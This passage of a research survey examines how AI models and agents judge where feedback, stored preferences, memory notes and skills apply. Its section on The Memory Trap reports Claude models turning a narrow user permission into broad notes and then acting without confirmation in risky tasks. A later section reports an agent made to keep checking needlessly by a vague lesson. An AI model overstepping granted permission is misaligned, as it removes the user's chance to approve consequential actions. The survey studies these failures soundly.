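| Preference term only | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
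| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

The overall score is the average of the in-scope score and one minus the out-of-scope change. A model that ignored the feedback would score 0.5, and training on the preference term alone scored lower than that. Most of the other methods scored little above 0.5 because they improved behaviour on one side of the boundary while worsening it on the other.

Stephan and colleagues say C3PO reduces overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. The average scores in the table fall by more, from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 0.353 or 70%. Stephan and colleagues also say C3PO follows the feedback about as well as prompting does, which is generous, since its in-scope score is 17% lower.

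People usually have more than one piece of feedback to give a model. In a small test with ten pairs of feedback, the researchers trained a separate set of weight changes for each piece and added the two sets together. The combined model did about as well on each piece as a model trained on that piece alone.

### Whose idea of scope the model learns

GPT-4 determines which prompts are in scope, so the trained model learns GPT-4's interpretation of the feedback. The test can't reveal a misinterpretation, because GPT-4 also wrote the test prompts, using the same categories. If GPT-4 had interpreted "emails to my boss" to include text messages, C3PO would have scored well for removing emojis from those messages. Nobody compared the prompts with what a particular user meant.

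The instructions to GPT-4 also leave out the hardest cases. In-scope prompts must be ones where a person would always edit the answer, and near-scope prompts must be ones where a person never would. A request to write a Python queue and explain how it works fits neither group. The trained model will still respond to such a request, but neither the training data nor the scores show whether the response is what the user wanted.

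The feedback was easier to interpret than ordinary speech. GPT-4 wrote half of it by combining an effect with a domain, as in "Use German when emailing my colleague Max", and the researchers wrote the other half, which was also meant for particular contexts. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can respect a limit stated in the feedback. A user who just says "stop using emojis" after reading a draft addressed to their boss gives the model much less information about where the advice applies.

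### Patches with a separate test of relevance

C3PO stores the scope of the feedback in the model's weights, where it is hard to inspect. An earlier design determined in a separate step whether a correction applies. In *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) corrected text classifiers with sentences of the form "if c, then q". For example, they corrected a classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative with "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

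A part called the gate estimates the probability g that condition c holds for the text x. A second part, the interpreter, makes a new prediction I using the information in q. The final prediction mixes this with the original prediction f:

prediction = g(x, c) × I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) × f(x)

Suppose the original classifier gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive, and the interpreter gives it 95%. If the gate assigns a probability of g = 0.9 that the patch applies, the combined prediction is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. For a review that mentions police finding a bomb in the restaurant, g should be close to 0, so the prediction stays close to the original.

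Murty and colleagues trained both parts on artificial reviews, replacing key adjectives with invented words such as "wug" whose meaning kept changing. Only the patch gave the current meaning, so the interpreter had to learn to use patches instead of memorising words. New patches then worked without further training.

The hardest test used real reviews that praised the food and criticised the service, or the reverse, with patches stating which of the two should decide the label. The patched classifier gave the required label in 79.6% of cases where a patch applied, up from 52.1%, and kept its original answer in 99.4% of cases where none did. Putting the patch in front of the review, without a gate, produced the required label in only 55.7% of cases where it applied. On two of three test sets, ordinary training took about 100 labelled examples or more to match the results of one to seven patches.

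The gate was less reliable in a task about whether two people are married. Six of the seven patches made the classifier worse when used alone, because the gate applied them to sentences where they didn't belong. Using all seven together raised the classifier's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, from 65.5 to 72.9. The gate's probabilities were wrong, but it often ranked the patches in the right order, and the system uses only the highest-ranked one. The system therefore can't combine two patches that both apply.

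A developer can edit or delete a patch at any time, which is harder to do with a change to a model's weights. But someone has to write the condition and prepare templates for each kind of patch in advance, and the gate has to check every patch against every text.

### Training on remarks about single answers

More recent work on verbal feedback has mostly dealt with a different question: how to train on remarks without first reducing them to a number. A reward of 0.8 could mean that an answer was correct but wordy, or that it was concise but full of typos. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers together with the remarks they received. The model learns to produce an answer o to prompt x given a remark c, with probability

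π(o|x, c) ∝ π₀(o|x) × P(c|x, o)

where P(c|x, o) is the chance that the answer would receive that remark. To get good answers, the user puts the remark they would like to be able to make, such as that the code is correct and efficient, in front of the prompt.

Suppose the original model writes a clumsy program 90% of the time and an elegant one 10% of the time. The clumsy program gets the remark "efficient and compact" 10% of the time, and the elegant one gets it 80% of the time. The chance of getting a clumsy program with that remark is then 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the chance of getting an elegant one with it is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Asking the model for a program that would get that remark therefore raises the chance of the elegant program from 10% to 47% (0.08 / 0.17). Luo and colleagues had the model generate answers this way, collected new remarks on them and trained it again. This approach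 matched or beat strong methods that use numerical rewards.

As with critique, each remark is about one answer to one prompt, so the question of where else it applies hardly comes up. If a user had a preference about emojis that was meant only for emails to their boss, nothing in the method would limit it to those emails.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, survey this field, including agents that look up written lessons while they work. They warn that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow any critique, including a wrong one. They also find no formal guarantees about when verbal feedback reduces the amount of experience an agent needs, though the proofs by Xu and colleagues are a partial exception.

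### Stored preferences with no stated scope

Assistants that store notes about their users constantly have to work out where each note applies. A note such as "prefers a humorous tone" usually doesn't include the situations where it applies, and the assistant may add it to every prompt, much like the first method in Stephan and colleagues' table.

In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked models to write formal messages on behalf of users who each had five stored preferences. The recipients included bank loan officers and tax officials. Three of the researchers independently marked which preferences suited each message. The table shows how often the models used preferences they should have left out, and how often they used suitable ones. The columns marked "told" give the results for models instructed to use only appropriate preferences.

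| Model | Unsuitable, used | Unsuitable, used (told) | Suitable, used | Suitable, used (told) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

Without the instruction, Gemini 3 Pro used unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones. Emojis and nicknames were the hardest to suppress, and one message to a financial advisor opened with a row of emojis. But the large effect of a single instruction suggests that some of these models could already judge which preferences were suitable, but followed every preference by default.

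The researchers dropped any case on which the three annotators disagreed, and avoided recipients such as a former partner, for whom the right tone depends on the relationship. The test therefore leaves out doubtful cases, as GPT-4's training prompts do.

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide if a preference should be ignored, mentioned alongside other suggestions, or allowed to determine the whole answer. Although the models were told to be selective, they usually failed to ignore a preference when they should have. People correctly ignored it 86% of the time, and four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time. GPT-5 was right 12% of the time, well below the 33% expected from guessing, so it was strongly biased towards using the preference. When there were several preferences at once, people judged all of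 them correctly in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%.

Feng and colleagues concluded that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Four models are weak evidence for such a trend, and the smallest of them had the lowest score.

Their remedy is to have the model consider why the user phrased the request as they did. Given stored preferences m and a request q, the probability of an intention i is

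P(i | m, q) ∝ P(q | i, m) × P(i | m)

In their example, a user who likes music with a strong rhythm asks for audio to fall asleep to. Based on the preference alone, the model might assign a 70% probability to the user wanting strong rhythms. But someone who wanted them would rarely ask for sleep audio, perhaps 2% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who wanted something calm. The weights are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the probability that the user wants strong rhythms falls to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.09), or about 13%. The method raised accuracy in judging intentions by about 35% and fixed nearly 80% of a set of known failures from a commercial assistant.

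Similarity between a request and a preference is a poor guide to whether the preference applies, as it was when Nguyen and colleagues' agents shared advice among similar states. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes "baiting" questions, which look related to a user's interests but aren't about them, much like near-scope prompts. A keen cyclist might ask how motorcycle engines work, for instance. GPT-4o-mini scored 99.6 out of 100 on these questions without memories, 59.0 with a simple system that retrieved memories, and between 36.6 and 46.2 with three more elaborate systems. The retrieved memories were often very similar to the question, so a filter based on similarity would have let them through.

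Newer models do better on easy cases. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and others with long simulated histories of social media and chatbot use. On general questions that needed no personalization, the models scored 75% to 87% for leaving it out. When the history contained a sensitive event that the answer shouldn't mention, scores ranged from 38% to 77%. Condensing the history into a short written memory lowered GPT-5.5's score on the general questions from 85% to 78%, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 75% to 78%. The even newer models tested in *PairPref*, such as Claude Opus 5, still used preferences where they didn't belong.

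### Asking the users themselves

In most of these tests, researchers or language models decided where a preference applied. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which users judged this instead. The 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had actually asked ChatGPT, one written with access to their stored memories and one without.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
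|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected questions where memories changed the answer most, so the figures don't describe everyday use, but they show a problem with letting a model judge scope. Among pairs where users had a clear preference, users chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 as the judge and 81% for a standard model for scoring answers. Training an assistant on such judgements would teach it to apply preferences more widely than its users want.

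A small model trained on the users' own choices predicted them with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.2. The small model's accuracy may be close to the limit, because when ten of the users repeated the task three days later, they made the same choice in only 73.9% of cases where they had first expressed a strong preference. The choices also reflected more than scope, since the two most important features in the trained model were the number of headings in an answer and its length.

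### Reasons as a guide to scope

A user can also explain the feedback. The person who wants no emojis in emails to their boss might add either that the boss finds emojis unprofessional or that the boss's email program displays them as empty boxes.

| Situation | No reason given | "Unprofessional" | "Empty boxes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text message to the boss | unclear | no emojis | emojis are fine |
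| Email to a colleague, with the boss in copy | unclear | probably no emojis | no emojis |
| Email to the boss, who now has a new email program | no emojis | no emojis | emojis are fine |

The reason makes clear whether the advice applies in cases that the sentence leaves open, and in the last row it also shows when the advice has expired. The user doesn't have to foresee any of these situations, whereas a soccer adviser would have needed a separate condition for each.

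Anthropic used reasons in this way for a whole model in *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). The document, which the company uses in training, mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the earlier version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, where they can be safer because a model that reasons from a purpose may also reason its way to an exception nobody intended.

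The evidence that reasons improve a model's judgement of scope is indirect. Yoon and colleagues examined cases where a model had correctly left out unsuitable preferences, and found that it had considered in turn whether each preference suited the recipient. In a letter to US immigration officials, for example, it rejected a school newsletter format because that could harm the application. But they chose these cases because the model had succeeded. They also compared versions with and without step-by-step reasoning in two model families, and in both, reasoning made the models use more unsuitable preferences by default. They reported the same comparison for only one family when the models were told to be selective, and there the reasoning version used fewer.

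When Stephan and colleagues' much smaller model first reasoned about whether the feedback applied, unwanted changes halved, but the in-scope score also fell by 41%. In both experiments, the model had to work out why a preference might or might not apply. A more direct test would be to give models the same feedback with and without the user's reason, and compare their answers to near-scope prompts the user had labelled.

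## Language-model agents that look up written lessons

An agent can keep advice as text and decide, at each task or step, which pieces to read. Stephan and colleagues instead trained feedback into a model's weights, and many assistants add every stored note to every prompt. As with Murty and colleagues' patches, a person can edit or delete a single lesson, and a lesson the agent doesn't read can't affect what it does. But the agent has to judge whether a lesson fits before using it.

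It also matters who wrote the lesson. A person giving advice has in mind certain situations where it applies, and the agent may misjudge which ones. When a model writes a lesson after its own failure, it has no adviser's intention to misjudge, so it only has to work out where following the lesson helps.

### Explanations carried to new Frogger maps

Harrison, Ehsan and Riedl (2018), in *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language*, built an early version of this design without a large language model. Their agent played Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must cross the screen past obstacles. They took explanations of moves made on one map, along the lines of "I went up because the space ahead was clear", and trained a translation network to infer the state and action each one described.

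On a new map, the agent checks how well each stored explanation describes its current state and picks the best match. It then turns that explanation into a probability for each action:

P(a) = exp( ℓ(a)/τ ) / Σ exp( ℓ(a′)/τ )

Here ℓ(a) is the log probability that the network assigns to the current state and action *a*, given the chosen explanation. The sum runs over all actions, and a larger τ gives the advice less weight. Suppose ℓ is −1 for up, −3 for left and for right, and −4 for down. With τ = 1, the advice assigns a probability of 76% to moving up, compared with only 37% when τ = 4.

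The agent multiplies these probabilities by those from its own Q-learning and rescales the products to sum to 1. If Q-learning gives the other three moves 30% each, the advice at τ = 1 raises the chance of moving up from 10% to 51%.

Harrison and colleagues tested the agent on three maps, with obstacles on 25%, 50% or 75% of the spaces. It learned much faster than a plain Q-learner, and faster than an agent that had the recorded moves but no explanations. On the middle map, only the agents with explanations settled on a policy within 25,000 episodes.

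The explanations came from a partly artificial grammar designed to sound human, so the test doesn't show how well the network would handle what people actually say. The paper states that the simulated teacher gave wrong feedback 60% or 80% of the time. Those figures are hard to reconcile with such fast learning, so they may be the shares of correct feedback.

This agent can't reject all of its advice as irrelevant, so an explanation that matches the current state badly can influence it as strongly as one that matches well. A bad match lowers ℓ for every action, but subtracting the same amount from every ℓ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

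### A robot that files corrections by object

In *Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections*, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2023) built DROC, a system for a robot arm that people correct while it works. For example, someone asks the robot to put the scissors in the top drawer, and it reaches for the scissors while the drawer is still closed. The person tells it to open the drawer first. When the robot misses the handle, the person says "move a little bit to the right".

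OpenAI's GPT-4 classifies each correction as being about the plan or the movement. Once the step or plan is finished, it summarises anything reusable and stores the summary under the task's name. For example, one correction becomes a general rule that the robot can hold only one thing at a time, and another becomes a position for gripping a particular handle.

The limit applies to everything the robot does, so the robot can look it up for any task, but the gripping position applies only to similar handles, and the name of a task doesn't describe the handle. To find the right position, GPT-4 picks out stored tasks with a similar meaning, and the system then compares images of the objects. For a drawer with a horizontal bar, the system retrieves the position learned on another bar, even if the stored task with the closest wording involved a drawer with a knob.

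Similar appearance can also mislead. To hang a cup on a rack, the robot must first turn it over if it is upright. For a red upright cup, it therefore needs the lesson from a blue upright cup, not from a red upside-down one. Zha and colleagues chose an image model that responds more to shape than to surface texture. The robot needed more corrections without the visual comparison.

In planning tests, the robot needed an average of 0 to 0.67 corrections on new tasks, depending on the type of lesson. A version that looked up whole saved plans, without extracting lessons from them, needed 1 to 1.5. These averages come from three trials per scenario. In the movement tests, three of the researchers gave the corrections, and they knew the system better than most owners would.

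One stored lesson was that the white shelf is full. The robot updates its record of objects after its own actions and after corrections. If somebody else emptied the shelf, nothing would prompt the robot to revise the lesson until a person objected.

### When the agent writes down more than the person said

DROC depends on GPT-4 to summarise the correction without changing its scope. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) found that much newer models often fail at this. They gave five of Anthropic's Claude models minor coding chores, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model then finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions.

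One note recorded that the user didn't want to confirm actions such as deletions and that the model should go ahead, but the user had said this about one harmless deletion. On a five-level permission scale, a judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on average.

The researchers then gave the models simulated tasks with much higher stakes, in which acting without a check would do harm. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. The chores all involved code, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks.

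To separate overgeneralising when writing a note from overgeneralising when acting on one, Liang and colleagues also gave the models the original conversation, which can't be broader than what the user said. Unsafe actions still rose to between 10% and 60%, so the models applied the permission too broadly even when they had the user's exact words. Writing a note usually made this worse. The judge's ratings of the notes' breadth did not consistently predict how often a model acted unsafely, so checking the wording of notes isn't enough.

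Every later task lay outside the user's permission by design, so the experiment can't show how much trouble the notes saved where they did apply. The notes also went into each session automatically. While handling a payment, an agent that looked up notes by topic might never have opened one about deleting files.

### Rules, evidence and skills

Many agents write lessons from the results of their own actions, with no person involved. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Feedback Loop*, studied how such an agent should manage its lessons when the world keeps changing. Their agent predicts share prices, and it learned from charts of five large American companies from 2013 to 2016. It works through about 16 predictions at a time:

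1. The agent looks at a chart of the last 20 days and predicts the next five.
2. A second model, the critic, compares the agent's reasoning with and without its rules, and judges from the actual prices which rules helped.
3. A proposer adds these judgements to a log for each rule. It also writes new rules for mistakes that no rule covers. Each rule has a condition that the agent can check on the chart, and a correction to make when the condition holds.
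4. A curator reads the logs and retires rules that keep failing. The agent no longer sees a retired rule, but the rule and its log stay on file.
5. The curator also updates a set of "skills", which are instructions about which rules to put first, what to do when two rules conflict, and when to abstain.

The logs can show that a rule needs a narrower condition. Suppose a rule to expect a rebound after a steep fall was right five times out of six when trading was heavy, and once out of six when it was light. Its overall score would be 50%, and the curator might discard it, but the log shows that it works when trading is heavy.

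Keeping the logs of retired rules lets the proposer check why a rule failed before it writes a similar one, and lets the curator detect when conditions have changed enough for an old rule to become relevant again. The Mario agent, by contrast, deleted its advice for good after 25 tries in an object state.

Cui and colleagues tested the finished rules and skills on prices from 2017. All four versions of the agent used the same model and differed only in how they handled lessons.

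| Handling of lessons | Direction predicted correctly | Average return per trade | Largest fall from a peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 51.2% | 0.16% | 34.5% |
| Every lesson kept | 46.3% | −0.08% | 35.2% |
| Lessons scored and rewritten | 51.1% | 0.14% | 24.4% |
| Logs, retirement and skills | 56.5% | 0.33% | 13.0% |

An agent that kept every lesson did worse than one with no lessons. Scoring and rewriting the lessons removed most of this loss in performance but didn't make the agent more accurate than one with no lessons, probably because evidence for a rule's old wording no longer counts once a model has rewritten the rule.

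The gain in the last row is less certain than it looks. A year has about 50 separate five-day periods, so five companies provide about 250 outcomes. That gives the accuracy a standard error of about 3 percentage points, or more if the companies' shares rise and fall together. The researchers repeated the test five times, but always on the same year. They also didn't test the logs and the skills separately, so either could account for the improvement.

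### A lesson that matches the words but not the condition

The share-price agent has few enough rules to read them all. An agent with hundreds of lessons has to look up a few, and most systems search for the ones most similar to the current task. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong.

An agent has to write a database query for the request "List customers aged at least 18". It writes "age > 18", which leaves out everyone who is exactly 18. A test shows that "age >= 18" gives the right result, so the agent stores the correction. The table shows the result of applying this lesson to two other requests.

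| New request | Words shared with the original | Should 18-year-olds be included? | Correct condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "List customers aged strictly above 18" | 4 of 6 | no | age > 18 |
| "Which members have turned 18?" | 1 of 6 | yes | age >= 18 |

A search for similar wording would return the lesson for the first request, where applying it makes a correct query wrong. The search might not return the lesson for the second request, where it is needed. A search that compares meanings would do better on the second request, but it could still return the lesson for the first, which is close to the original in topic as well as wording.

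COUNTERMEM therefore stores a condition with each lesson, in this case that the request must include the boundary value. When an action fails, the system tries up to four small changes from the same starting point and stores a change only if a test confirms that it helped. On a later task, the agent first drafts an answer. The program removes any lesson whose condition doesn't fit, ranks the rest by relevance and past usefulness, and passes up to three to a selector, which picks one or none. The selector learns this choice by Q-learning, with a reward for completing the task and penalties for failed attempts and extra computation, so it can learn to pick none when the draft is already right, even if a lesson is relevant.

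Pu and colleagues compared this system with four earlier ones that store lessons, experiences or procedures. They used two language models, two types of agent and four kinds of task. COUNTERMEM raised the score in all 16 comparisons with an agent that had no added memory, while the earlier systems lowered it in 38 of 64. Those scores vary erratically, so some of the drops are probably noise, and the researchers had adapted the older systems to their own setup. Still, an unchecked lesson was about as likely to hurt as to help.

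The damage can be severe when a lesson is a complete procedure. *STRATA* (2026) describes an agent in ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments. For tasks about finding living things, its memory returned the steps for a task with similar wording but the opposite goal. The agent followed them exactly and scored −100 with one language model and −80 with another, although an agent without memory could solve the task. The remedy was to link lessons with opposite goals, so that looking up one also brings up the right procedure and a warning, which the agent still has to heed. Adding these links by hand raised the average score in ScienceWorld from 78.7 to 89.8, and adding them by an automatic rule raised it to 96.7.

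More abstract lessons are less dangerous, but a model that merges several experiences into one lesson can leave out the condition under which the lesson holds. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) gives an example from the same game, the lesson that a lighter, fire source or oven may be necessary in tasks that change the state of a substance. This would mislead an agent that has to freeze water rather than boil it. Vague caution can also do harm. In an example from *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), the lesson "interpret bulb behavior with caution" makes an agent keep looking for faults in a circuit after a correct reading, until time runs out.

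### Skills that people have chosen and checked

Outside the Cui system, a "skill" usually means a folder of instructions for a type of task, sometimes with programs and reference material. The folder has a one-line description that helps an agent decide whether to open it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, defines a skill as including the conditions under which it applies.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such skills help. In the first version, curated skills raised the share of tasks that agents completed by 16.2 percentage points, while skills the agents wrote for themselves lowered it by 1.3 on average. In a later version with newer models and 87 tasks, curated skills raised the share by a similar amount, from 33.9% to 50.5%. Self-written skills lowered results much more than before, by 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points for the three agents tested.

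"Curated" means that people chose and checked the skills. These people may not have written every word of them, because the screening for machine-written text covered only the task instructions.

The best skills supplied a fact or method that the agent would not have thought of. In one task, agents had to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Agents without the skill improvised their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. Agents with the skill, which named the distribution that US government hydrologists use and explained how to compute it, succeeded 68.5% of the time.

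Shorter skills helped more than exhaustive ones:

| Length of the skill documents | Tasks | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Tasks with one to three skills also gained more (18 to 19 points) than tasks with four or more (10 points). Long documents may include advice that doesn't apply to the task, which agents follow anyway. But each task had its own skills, so the long documents may instead have gone with tasks that instructions can't help much. Only five tasks had comprehensive documents. A better test would give agents a short and a long version of the same skill.

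The 13 tasks where curated skills lowered the results provide more direct evidence about scope. Li and colleagues examined runs from such tasks and found skills that prescribed one correct but elaborate method without giving its limits. Agents followed it even where a simpler approach would have worked. The harm was small, though, with a largest drop of 7.4 points, or four fewer successes in 54 attempts, and some of the drops are probably due to chance.

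The results for self-written skills are weaker evidence about scope than they seem. In the later version, one session of the agent wrote the skill without solving the task, and a fresh session then attempted the task with the skill available. The skills were therefore guesses about what would help, whereas the rules of Cui and colleagues came from mistakes and their consequences. The researchers examined 12 runs with two of the agents, and in 10 of them the second session never opened the skill. Those unopened skills couldn't have helped, but that doesn't explain why the results were worse than those of an agent with no skill. Part of the drop came from runs in which writing the skill used up the time for the task.

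When agents did read their own skills, overgeneralisation was sometimes the problem. For a task with a 3D scan, the model wrote that the coordinates were in millimetres, as they often are in such files. The next session trusted this and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against exactly this assumption. (The researchers later changed the marking to accept millimetres as well, so even they found the units ambiguous.)

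The self-written skill that succeeded most clearly had the opposite fault. The model wrote it in the workspace where the task took place, and it listed the exact parts of the web page that needed fixing. It worked every time, while the curated skill never did, but it would be useless for any other page. When a test has only one version of each task, its results can't show whether a skill teaches a general lesson or just lists the answers for that task.

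### Finding the right skill in a large library

In SkillsBench, people had already matched the skills to the tasks, so the gain of about 16 points shows how much good advice helps when someone else has decided where it applies. In practice, an agent usually has to choose from whatever is in its library. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested the same tasks under increasingly realistic conditions. It first added irrelevant skills to the curated ones, then had agents search a large collection, and finally removed the curated skills from that collection. The benefit shrank at each stage, and in the hardest conditions agents did barely better than with no skills.

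Agents that revised their search terms and inspected the candidates found more suitable skills than agents that relied on a single search. But *SkillRet* (2026) found that even the best ready-made search model was poor at picking the right skill for a request.

An agent can also rewrite a skill to suit the current task before following it. In the *In the Wild* study, this recovered much of the lost benefit when the skills were already reasonably relevant. On a separate set of tasks, searching and rewriting together raised the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.7% to 65.5%. However, the model could also keep an instruction but drop its condition when rewriting, the same mistake that Liang and colleagues found in its notes.
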